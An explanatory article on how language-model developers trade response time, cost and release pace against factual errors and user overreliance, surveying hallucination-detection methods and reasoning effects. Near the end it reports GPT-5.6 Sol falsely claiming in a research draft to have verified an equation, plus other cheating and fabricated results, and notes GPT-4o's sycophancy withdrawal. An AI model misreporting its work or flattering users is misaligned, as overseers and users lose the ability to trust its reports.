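# Speed, cost and accuracy in language models: should developers slow down to reduce errors and overreliance?

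## What is being traded against what?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them for facts, computer code, letters and medical advice. The answers read smoothly whether they are true or false, and many people act on them without checking. Developers can make false answers rarer by letting a model compute for longer, having it look things up, training it to decline some questions, or testing it for more months before releasing it to the public. These methods can make answers slower or more expensive, leave more questions unanswered, or delay a model's release, and people disagree about how much of this developers should accept.

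### One question, two answers

Adam Tauman Kalai studies why language models make things up. He and his co-workers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of his doctoral dissertation, a question with a single right answer. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

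When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, a model that answers immediately can use only its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It produces a title that sounds like a computer science dissertation. A slower model might spend a minute writing working notes that the user does not see, searching the web, and comparing a university library's catalogue entry with the list of publications on Kalai's own page before it replies. It can still be wrong, since catalogues have gaps and a search may turn up a different Kalai, but its answer is based on something it has looked up.

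Both models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The serving cost is what the developer spends on inference for one question, and the response time, or latency, is how long the user waits. A model writes its tokens one after another, so long working notes increase both.

Developers publish their prices but seldom their serving costs. Companies that build on OpenAI's models pay per token for both the text they send and the text they receive, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* explains. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Luna, near the bottom of OpenAI's range, cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists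 prices of $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's model for the hardest work. The table below prices the dissertation question on both models. The token counts and times are illustrative assumptions, and the prices exclude any fee for the web search.

| | Fast answer (GPT-6 Luna) | Slow answer (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 50 | 10,000, mostly web pages |
| Tokens written | 50 | 5,000, mostly hidden notes |
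| Response time | about a second | about a minute |
| Price | $0.00003 | $0.28 |

The slow answer costs more than nine thousand times as much. At list prices, answering a hundred million such questions a day would cost $3,000 with fast answers and $28 million with slow ones, though OpenAI's own serving cost is presumably lower. The gap arises because Astra's tokens cost 80 times as much as Luna's and the slow answer uses 150 times as many tokens. If Luna did the same reading and note-taking, the price would be about a third of a cent per answer, but Luna might not do it as well.

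The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's guide for software developers lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. It suggests "none" for uses such as voice and classification, where speed is critical. It recommends the second-highest level for jobs such as deep research and security review, but only when the customer's own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra time and money. Depending on the problem, the model's reasoning may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI charges for these tokens as output, although the customer never sees them. A customer who sets the token limit too low can pay for the reasoning and receive no visible answer.

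Ordinary ChatGPT users mostly get the model OpenAI has chosen for them. Android Authority's *ChatGPT's default model is now more direct, more clear, and less wrong* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the default became GPT-5.5 Instant, a model designed to be fast, with Thinking and Pro versions available to users who look for them. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had relied on a router to decide whether a fast or a slow model handled each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes that arrangement and compares the models' accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, the fast model got 46% right and 47% wrong, while the slower reasoning model did better, with 55% right and 40% wrong.

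### Errors, hallucinations and overreliance

A factual error is any false statement in an answer, whatever its cause. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. If a chatbot says Kalai may have been born on 10 September but that it isn't sure, and the date is wrong, the reply contains a factual error but no hallucination. The difference matters to readers because, as Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, a confident error gives them no cue to check.

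Researchers do not use the word "hallucination" consistently. Kim and colleagues reviewed the papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Two published "hallucination rates" may therefore measure different things. The results also depend on whether claims or answers are counted. When OpenAI compared the GPT-5 reasoning model with its predecessor o3 on typical ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5's share of individual claims with any error was 65% smaller, and its share of answers with at least one major error was 78% smaller.

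Kim and colleagues also propose a test that bears on whether a longer answer would help. They ask the model the same question in about ten different wordings, none of which adds a hint. If any wording produces the right answer, the information was already in the model, and changes that need little extra computation at the time of answering may recover it. If none does, the model probably needs the fact from outside, through a search or more training. For example, a minute of extra reasoning without access to a library catalogue may do little to help a model find the title of an obscure dissertation.

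Overreliance occurs when a user accepts or acts on a model's wrong output because they trusted it more than it deserved. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is an action, such as putting a chatbot's insecure code into a product. Trust is the state of mind that often leads to it. The opposite failure is underreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice.

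A language model can make errors without its users overrelying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. If the lawyers had looked the cases up, the model's errors would have been the same, but the lawyers would only have lost some time. Users can also fail to check an answer that happens to be correct. A user who copies such an answer comes to no harm and, by the definition above, has not overrelied, but would have copied a wrong answer just as readily.

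Studies that record only whether people accepted right or wrong outputs cannot show which users were right by luck. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) contrasts these outcome measures with a smaller body of work on how thoroughly people read, edit or verify a model's outputs. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026) separate skepticism (noticing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision), and criticize researchers for often conflating them. Someone can suspect an answer is wrong, skip the check because it takes ten minutes, and use the answer anyway.

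*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, measures reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. It uses both rates because a person who rejects everything a chatbot writes will catch every error but get no help.

These rates don't settle how much trust an answer deserves. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) imagines a person who gets 60% of decisions right alone and has an AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. The person will occasionally follow a wrong recommendation. That is a mistake if judged by its outcome, but the paper argues for judging the strategy, which was sensible because nobody could have known beforehand which recommendation was wrong. If that is right, a more accurate model makes it more reasonable to accept answers unchecked, and some of the errors that still get through don't mean that users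 were careless.

The danger from wrong answers thus depends on how often a model is confidently wrong and how often people rely on those answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies the two rates and gets nearly 10% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Developers can try to lower either rate.

### Two meanings of speed

People who complain that AI companies move too fast may mean response time (how many seconds a user waits) or release pace (how soon a developer releases a model after training it). Developers set the two separately. They can spend six months testing a model that answers quickly before releasing it, or release a slow one the week its training ends.

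Developers released models quickly in 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out at the beginning of September and, according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about eleven weeks later, on 17 November.

Some faults depend more on how quickly a model is released than on how quickly it responds. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a newly deployed version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The GPT-5 system card notes that changing a model's training reduces sycophancy more than changing its standing instructions does. Taking longer over each reply would probably not have fixed the problem, but a few more weeks of testing might have caught it.

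Releases can also reduce errors. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in internal tests. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, but didn't say how OpenAI had tested it. Both figures come from the company itself, so they deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, delaying a release keeps people on an older, less accurate model for longer.

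### What a developer can give up

A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can pay for them in four ways.

- Money. A larger model, more reasoning tokens, a search or a second model that checks the first all raise the serving cost.
- Seconds. Reasoning and searching take time. Money and seconds often rise together, but a developer can run several attempts side by side and compare them, which multiplies the cost and adds much less to the wait.
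- Answers. The model can abstain, that is, decline to answer or say "I don't know". This costs almost nothing to compute, but the user leaves without an answer, including on some questions that the model would have got right.
- Months. The developer can keep a finished model back for more testing and training, and the public does without it in the meantime.

How much is lost for each gain varies a good deal. In a comparison OpenAI published using SimpleQA, the older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It gave 2 percentage points fewer correct answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones. o4-mini would still rank higher on a scoreboard that counts only correct answers, and such scoreboards give developers a reason to train models to guess. Because these are two different models,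 the figures don't show how many correct answers either one would lose by abstaining more, but they do suggest that the loss can be small.

These burdens also fall on different people. The developer bears the serving cost first and may pass it on through prices or usage limits. Under the GPT-5 arrangement, users who reached their limit got a smaller version of the model. Users also wait longer for responses and go without an answer when the model doesn't give one. When a release is delayed, the developer forgoes revenue and the public goes without the model. When nobody catches an error, the person harmed is the user or someone who never used the chatbot, such as the client of those lawyers.

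### The dispute

One side holds that the harm from errors justifies slower and more expensive answers, even if that means a minute's wait or a few more cents. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate produces many false answers. If people ask a hundred million factual questions a day and one answer in a hundred is confidently wrong, they get a million false answers daily. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, observes that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures, but users who overrely on AI don't catch those failures. Ibrahim and colleagues list errors that such users can miss, from unsafe treatment plans to security holes in software, and argue that developers must make measuring and mitigating overreliance central to how they deploy their models.

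Opponents of slowing down reply that delay and higher costs also do harm. Most questions are not about medicine or law, so a slower default would make everyone wait to spare a few people a mistake. Higher serving costs lead to higher prices or tighter usage limits, which most hurt people who have no doctor or lawyer to ask instead. Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024) lists people abandoning a product among the possible results of relying on AI too much or too little. Users can easily switch to a rival's chatbot, and if they choose a faster one that makes more mistakes, the careful developer loses customers and the public is worse informed.

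## How can errors be caught while the model is answering, and what does each method add in time and cost?

Catching a wrong answer before the user reads it takes extra computation. The system can ask the model the question again, have the model check its own answer, search for evidence, or use another model. Some of these methods rewrite the answer. Others only detect a likely error, and the developer must still decide how the system should respond, for example by warning the user or starting a web search.

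How long the user waits depends on whether the extra calls (requests to a model) run in parallel or in sequence. Calls that don't need each other's results can run in parallel. Ten parallel calls of two seconds each cost ten times as much as one, but they all finish in little more than two seconds. Calls that build on each other have to run in sequence, so ten of them take twenty seconds. If a method runs several stages in sequence, with parallel calls within each stage, the total cost includes every call, but the user waits only for the slowest call in each stage.

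### Asking the same question ten times

A model picks each token partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but its guesses vary more. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the capital of France. A model that has learned it will answer Paris every time, while one that hasn't might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin. Kalai's chatbot varied in the same way when it gave him three different dissertation titles.

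In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured how much answers varied in meaning rather than wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their method has three steps.

1. The model answers the question once at low temperature, which gives the reply to be judged, and ten more times at a higher temperature.
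2. A language model sorts the ten samples into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The system computes the semantic entropy, SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the samples in group i.

Suppose a model answers the dissertation question ten times and gives one title seven times, another twice and a third once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their terms in the sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. The same split comes to 1.16 bits in papers that use base-2 logarithms. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, which gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

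Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights each group of answers by the probabilities the model gave to their tokens. Counting the answers in each group worked about as well and needs only their text, so customers without access to those probabilities can use it.

The developer then chooses a threshold, the entropy above which the system treats an answer as unreliable. At 0.6 nats, the system would flag the 7-2-1 split but not an 8-2 split (0.50 nats). Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones. A developer can tune it on questions with known answers, or decide what share of questions to flag and set the threshold to match. Kossen and colleagues chose theirs without an answer key, using the value that best divided the entropies in their data into a low cluster and a high one.

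A detector's mix of caught errors and false alarms changes with its threshold, so researchers usually score it by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of that time on five sets of questions, from trivia to school arithmetic. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings.

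A method with an AUROC of 0.79 is useful but still makes many mistakes. For example, one threshold might catch 62% of wrong answers but also flag 20% of right ones. If a model got 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, that threshold would stop about 185 of the wrong answers and 140 of the right ones. The error rate among the remaining 675 answers would be 17%, down from 30%.

The sorting step causes some false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave only the year and others gave the full date. The sorting step treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was high even though the model had not contradicted itself.

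Ten extra samples cost about ten times as much to generate as one answer. Kossen and colleagues put the usual increase at five- to tenfold, depending on the number of samples. Sorting the ten answers adds 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, but a small model can make them. Sampling a small model repeatedly can still be much cheaper than switching to a large one. At the list prices given earlier, eleven fast answers to the dissertation question from GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.0003, compared with $0.28 for one slow answer from GPT-6.2 Astra.

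The model can generate the samples in parallel, so the user waits for the longest one and then for the sorting. The delay is more noticeable in a chatbot that displays text as the model writes it. The chatbot must either hold back the answer until the check is complete or show it immediately and add a warning later.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) later reached the same detection quality with 59% as many samples, or about six instead of ten. Its program keeps a running estimate of the entropy and of how uncertain that estimate is. It also uses the probability the model gave to each answer, since a meaning must be at least as probable as the answers that express it. One version stops sampling once the estimate is certain enough, so harder questions get more samples. This saves money but can take longer, because each sample must finish before the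 next can start. Drawing samples in small batches would be a compromise.

Another way to summarise the groups is to take the share of samples in the largest one as the model's confidence, as Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. This measure can disagree with entropy. A 5-5 split looks safer than the 7-2-1 split by entropy, which is lower (0.69), but riskier by the size of its largest group, which is smaller. Wang and colleagues also point out that the largest group's share overstates confidence, because the system picks the largest group and measures its share on the same samples. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more frequent one will make up about 62% of ten samples on average. Choosing the answer on one batch and measuring its share on another removes this source of inflation.

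### Falsehoods that the model repeats

Sampling measures how much a model's answers agree, but answers that agree can still be false. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They exclude cases where a model has learned a common misconception from its training data. In those cases, all ten samples would repeat the misconception and the entropy would be 0.

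Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled Llama 3 8B, a small open model, ten times per question on a set of general-knowledge questions. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. Checking for disagreement between outputs can't catch these, whatever threshold is used. Hallucinations that repeat the same falsehood in different words would add to that share.

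Some of these repeated errors occur even though the model has learned the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models produced a significant proportion of their hallucinations on such questions with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy and other methods. *HACK* (2025) found that lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of confident hallucinations in the Mistral models it tested. A developer who lowers the temperature to make samples more consistent therefore also weakens the check.

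The rewording test that Kim and colleagues propose can catch some of these errors. If ten samples of the original wording all repeat the same error, asking the question in ten different wordings may still produce a different answer, at roughly the same cost. Rewording cannot expose an error that the model makes confidently under every wording, which Kim and colleagues call a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for almost the opposite, an error that changes from one sample to the next.

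Li and colleagues tried to make repeated errors less common by training the model further on many differently worded versions of each correct answer, which encouraged it to vary its replies. Variation in meaning increased mainly where the model was hallucinating. On trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.778 to between 0.807 and 0.816 for Llama 3 8B, and from 0.732 to as much as 0.839 for Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary further training alone raised Qwen's AUROC to 0.803, so varied wording accounts for only part of that gain. The extra training is a one-time cost for the developer, but checking each answer still requires sampling multiple replies.

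Errors are harder to catch in long answers because a model that has made one false claim tends to make others consistent with it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims by four Qwen3 models against the web and computed semantic entropy for the unsupported ones. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. These follow-on errors were nearly four times as common, so semantic entropy was weakest at detecting the majority of errors. This is a single-author preprint about small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

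The scores also depend heavily on the questions. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, little better than chance. A detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other measurements, including how stable an answer is under rewording, reached 0.825 in its best run. Developers would therefore have to test any detector on their own users' questions before relying on a published score.

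### Asking the model to check itself

The cheapest check is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is likely to be true. This adds one short call, which can't start until the answer is finished. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4, this check was much worse than semantic entropy at detecting false claims in biographies.

P(True), a more elaborate form of self-verification, also starts with a set of sampled answers. The model reads them alongside its best answer and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the confidence score. The prompt can include up to 20 solved examples. P(True) needs the same parallel samples as semantic entropy, plus one more call after them, yet its average AUROC in the 2024 tests was 0.698, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy.

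Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so today's much more capable models might do better. In newer work on a different task, Wang and colleagues asked five commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, difficult open-ended questions and compared the confidence the models stated with the confidence implied by repeated sampling. Confidence from sampling matched the models' accuracy better in the large majority of cases. A model's own rating is a weak check partly because the parameters that produced the mistake also produce the rating.

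Chain-of-verification, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, makes the model work harder for its verdict. It has four steps.

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It lists questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question separately, ideally without seeing the draft.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with those answers.

To check a short biography of Kalai that it has drafted, the model would generate questions about where he took his doctorate, who supervised his thesis and where he works. The draft is hidden while it answers them because a model with its earlier mistake in view is likely to repeat it, as Chakrabarti's results on runs of false claims also suggest.

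With seven questions, chain-of-verification adds nine model calls: one to plan the questions, seven to answer them and one to rewrite the draft. The seven answers can run in parallel, so the user waits for three more rounds. In Meta's tests on biographies by an early Llama model, the share of facts supported by a reference source rose from about 56% to 71%. The method misses errors that no question covers and falsehoods that the model repeats when asked separately. Newer reasoning models can do some of this drafting and checking in their hidden reasoning, so a separate chain may help them less than it helped the models of 2023.

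### Looking for evidence

A system can catch a falsehood that the model always repeats by consulting a source other than the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches the web or a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The simplest form needs no extra model call, but the answer must wait for the search and the model has more text to read. In the earlier example, reading 10,000 tokens of web pages accounted for $0.08 of the slow answer's $0.28 cost.

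When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage from which the answer to a trivia question was easy to find, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. Its answers also became more consistent, with semantic entropy falling from 1.84 to 0.50. These results are closer to the largest gain to expect than to a typical one, because the researchers supplied a suitable passage every time, and a real search may not find one.

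Even with the right document in the prompt, a model can contradict it or add things it doesn't contain. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. For example, if a booking costs 1,078.84 Canadian dollars, a summary that gives the price as 899.50 contains an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that the correct price is about what a new iPhone costs would be extrinsic, even if true. Kossen and colleagues note that retrieval is also less likely to help when the mistake is in the reasoning.

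*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends using retrieval to draw answers from sources a hospital has approved in advance, partly because the system can then decline to answer when those sources contain no evidence.

The search can also come after the answer, as in SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method that researchers at Google DeepMind and their co-workers published in 2024. A language model splits a long answer into individual claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. It then sends search queries about each claim and judges whether the results support it.

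Suppose an answer contains seven claims, and each claim needs one call for rewriting, three for writing search queries and one for the verdict. With the call that splits the answer into claims, the total is 36 extra calls and 21 searches. The system can check all seven claims in parallel, so the user waits for about six rounds of calls and three of searching. That may be acceptable for a research report but is probably too slow for a voice assistant.

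The DeepMind team built SAFE to grade models, so its results show how well it judges claims but reveal little about how many errors it would remove from a live chatbot. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of claims. The team re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human raters. It can miss errors when the search results are poor, and it cannot detect important omissions because it checks only what an answer contains.

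Semantic entropy can also check an answer claim by claim, without search. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy across the six questions, with the original claim counted as one of the answers to each. This takes about 20 calls per claim, or about 140 for an average biography, more than in the SAFE example. The method detected false claims better than either form of self-verification, but the model often wrote questions that did not fit the claim, and the researchers name that step as the main source of mistakes.

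### Bringing in another model

A judge model reads a finished answer and rates it. This adds one model call, which can't start until the answer is complete. Jing and colleagues at Expedia asked several models to rate from 1 to 5 how faithful a text was to its source, such as a customer service conversation. They then planted errors in five-sentence summaries. GPT-4's average rating was 4.90 for correct summaries, 3.23 for summaries with one contradictory sentence, and 1.06 for those with five. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, still gave 4.65 when every sentence contained a contradiction, so it was almost useless as a judge.

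GPT-4 took 6.8 seconds and cost $0.045 per check when it had to explain its rating. Without the explanation, it took 1.5 seconds but rated more leniently. GPT-4o mini took about a second and cost $0.0003, and a small model trained for such comparisons took 0.007 seconds when it processed texts in batches. These models and prices date from 2024, and a developer would now choose newer models. Asking a judge to explain its rating probably still takes longer, because it has to generate more tokens.

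Jing and colleagues recommend a fast judge for the first pass and a stronger one, with explanations, for cases that need a closer look. If GPT-4o mini cleared 80% of texts and sent the rest to GPT-4, the average check would take 2.4 seconds instead of 6.8 and cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for every text. But any error that the fast judge cleared would get through. Strong judges also raise false alarms. GPT-4 gave the lowest rating to 6.8% of 1,393 correct sentences, mainly because a sentence on its own left out part of the conversation.

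A judge model that compares an answer with a source cannot detect errors in the source. Without a source, it can rely only on its training, and because developers train many models on much the same text, it may have learned the same error it is supposed to catch.

A stronger model can also steer a smaller one as it writes. Chakrabarti had the stronger model score the possible next tokens. Where the two models diverged sharply, the system shifted the smaller one away from the tokens on which their disagreement was unusual. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best setting for each model. It is also unclear why a developer who is already running the stronger model for every answer wouldn't let it write the answer.

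Cascades and routers avoid that expense by using the stronger model on only some of the questions. A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first, then to the stronger one if the cheap model's answer appears uncertain, for example because its sampled answers differ. A router selects the model beforehand, from the question alone. OpenAI used a router with GPT-5 but has since withdrawn it.

If the fast model takes a second, the slow one takes a minute, and one question in five needs the slow one, the average wait is 13 seconds with a cascade and 12.8 with a router. Few users would wait close to the average time, since four in five would get an answer in about a second and the rest would wait about a minute. A developer can remove the extra second that a cascade adds to the slow answers by starting both models together and stopping the slow one when it isn't needed, but then pays for some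 work that nobody uses.

A cascade misses the same errors as its uncertainty check, so it fails when the cheap model is confidently wrong. A router fails when a hard question looks easy. "When was Adam Kalai born?" resembles many simple trivia questions, and nothing in its wording shows that a fast model will probably invent a date. A cascade has more information than a router because it can examine an attempted answer. Neither method can make the slow model's own answers more accurate, so they mostly save money and time.

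### Reading uncertainty inside the model

Estimating uncertainty by sampling costs ten times as much, so it is probably too expensive to do for every question put to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Kossen and colleagues found a way to estimate uncertainty at almost no extra cost, using a probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe is a small statistical formula that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability.

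To train a semantic entropy probe, Kossen and colleagues had a model answer many questions, stored its hidden states, and sampled ten more answers to each question. They labelled each question as high or low in semantic entropy, and the probe learned to predict the label from the hidden states. The developer pays for the extra samples only once, during training. The labels don't require known correct answers, because they are based on how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

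Across models and sets of questions, the probes predicted whether entropy would be high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Predicting whether an answer is wrong is harder, and the probes came close to semantic entropy from ten samples but did not match it. On unfamiliar types of question, they did better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, by about 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale for three small models giving short answers. On familiar types, the two performed about equally well.

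A probe can work before the model starts answering. When Kossen and colleagues read the hidden states at the end of the question, the predictions were only slightly worse than at the end of the answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work that predicts from the question alone whether the answer will be correct. A router could use such a signal to flag the question about Kalai's birthday as harder than it looks, without waiting for a failed attempt.

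*SEReDeEP* (2025) also uses semantic entropy and its probes to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented models, which search for information before they answer.

Probes need access to the model's hidden states, which its developer has but a company that pays to use it over the internet usually does not. They also share the weakness of the measure they predict. If a model repeats a falsehood in all ten samples, the entropy of its answers is low, so even a probe that predicts entropy perfectly will miss the falsehood.

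Estimating uncertainty therefore need not be expensive, although the cheapest estimate is not the best one. A developer can run a probe on every question and use the more expensive methods only on those it flags. If the probe flags one question in five and the system draws ten extra samples for each, the average is two extra samples per question, and users who ask the other four wait no longer than before. Falsehoods that the model repeats consistently would still get past both checks, so the system would have to search for evidence on any question where a mistake could do serious harm, whether or not the probe flags it.

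The table compares the methods for a single answer. The AUROC figures measure how well each method detects errors. The number of errors that reach users also depends on the threshold for flagging an answer and on what the system does with flagged answers.

| Method | Extra calls | Extra waiting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 samples in parallel, plus sorting | The slowest sample, then the sorting | AUROC 0.790 for Farquhar and colleagues; 0.595 on the benchmark in *BEACON* |
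| Semantic entropy with fewer samples | About 6 | Similar, or longer if each sample waits for the last | Same detection quality as with 10, for Ciosek and colleagues |
| Self-verification, P(True) | 10 samples in parallel, then 1 call | The slowest sample, then a short call | AUROC 0.698 for Farquhar and colleagues |
| Chain-of-verification | 9 for seven questions | Three rounds | Supported facts up from about 56% to 71% (Meta, 2023) |
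| Retrieval before answering | None in the simplest form, plus a search | The search and the reading | Accuracy up from 26% to 78% with a suitable passage, for Kossen and colleagues |
| Claim-by-claim search | About 36 for seven claims, plus 21 searches | About six rounds of calls and three of searching | 72% agreement with human raters (SAFE, 2024) |
| Judge model | 1 | 0.4 to 6.8 seconds with the 2024 language models | GPT-4's rating down from 4.90 to 1.06 when every sentence was wrong, for Jing and colleagues |
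| Stronger model steering each token | A second model runs throughout | Some at every token | 35% to 74% fewer unsupported claims, for Chakrabarti |
| Cascade | 1 slow answer, for some questions | None if the fast answer stands, otherwise the whole slow answer | Depends on the two models and the uncertainty check |
| Router | A quick classification | Almost none beyond the chosen model's own time | Depends on the two models and how well it spots hard questions |
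| Semantic entropy probe | None | Almost none | Close to semantic entropy with 10 samples, but below it, for Kossen and colleagues |

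## Does more thinking time make answers more accurate?

Reasoning models do some of this checking themselves, in their hidden working notes. A given model usually makes fewer false statements on hard questions when its notes are longer, but on some factual questions longer notes don't help or even increase errors. Switching to a newer model has often reduced errors more than giving the old one extra time.

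### How reasoning removes errors

If a model writes down Kalai's university, supervisor and early papers before it names his dissertation, it predicts the title from all of that text, which makes the right title more likely. It can also write down two possible titles and compare them, which may reveal that one belongs to a different Kalai. If it can search, it may write that it is unsure and look the title up.

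OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning when it leads to a good result. According to the GPT-5 system card (the safety report published with the model), this training teaches models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, gives some idea of how much reasoning helps a model recall facts. Without web access, GPT-5's reasoning model got 9 percentage points more questions right than its fast model. In the previous generation, the reasoning model o3 got 54% right and the fast model GPT-4o got 44%. o3 still got 46% wrong, probably because it had never learned many of those answers.

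### How reasoning adds errors

A model that has reasoned for longer may write a longer answer, with more claims that could be false. If each claim has a probability p of being false and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of claims. With ten claims and a 2% error rate, that share is 18%. If more reasoning halves the error rate to 1% but lengthens the answer to 25 claims, the share rises to 22%, so whether reasoning appears to improve accuracy depends on whether one measures errors per claim or the share of answers with an error. False claims tend to come in runs, as Chakrabarti found, so the real shares would be lower than the formula gives.

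OpenAI's later GPT-5 system cards report both measures. According to Aigazine, a secondary source, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%, so the rate of false claims fell by nearly half and the rate of faulty answers by about a third. Newer models aren't always more accurate, though. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on both measures than GPT-5, which had rates of 1.1% and 7.3%.

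A run of false claims can also start in the hidden notes. If the notes begin with the wrong university, the model may add a supervisor who taught there and a title that suits the supervisor's field. The user then gets a story that is more convincing than a bare guess.

Very long reasoning carries another risk when the model is carrying out a task rather than answering a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, edited a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation. It had not done so, and the script's output was the known result, which had been supplied to it. OpenAI had seen other cases of cheating and fabricated research results. It suspects that the model's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts partly causes them, but says they remain rare.

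The best-known evidence against reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3. In April 2025, OpenAI published the model's results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 got 59% right but hallucinated on 33%, while the older reasoning model o1 got 47% right and hallucinated on 16%. The smaller o4-mini got 36% right and hallucinated on 48%. OpenAI attributed o3's results to its making more claims overall, which produced more true claims and more false ones.

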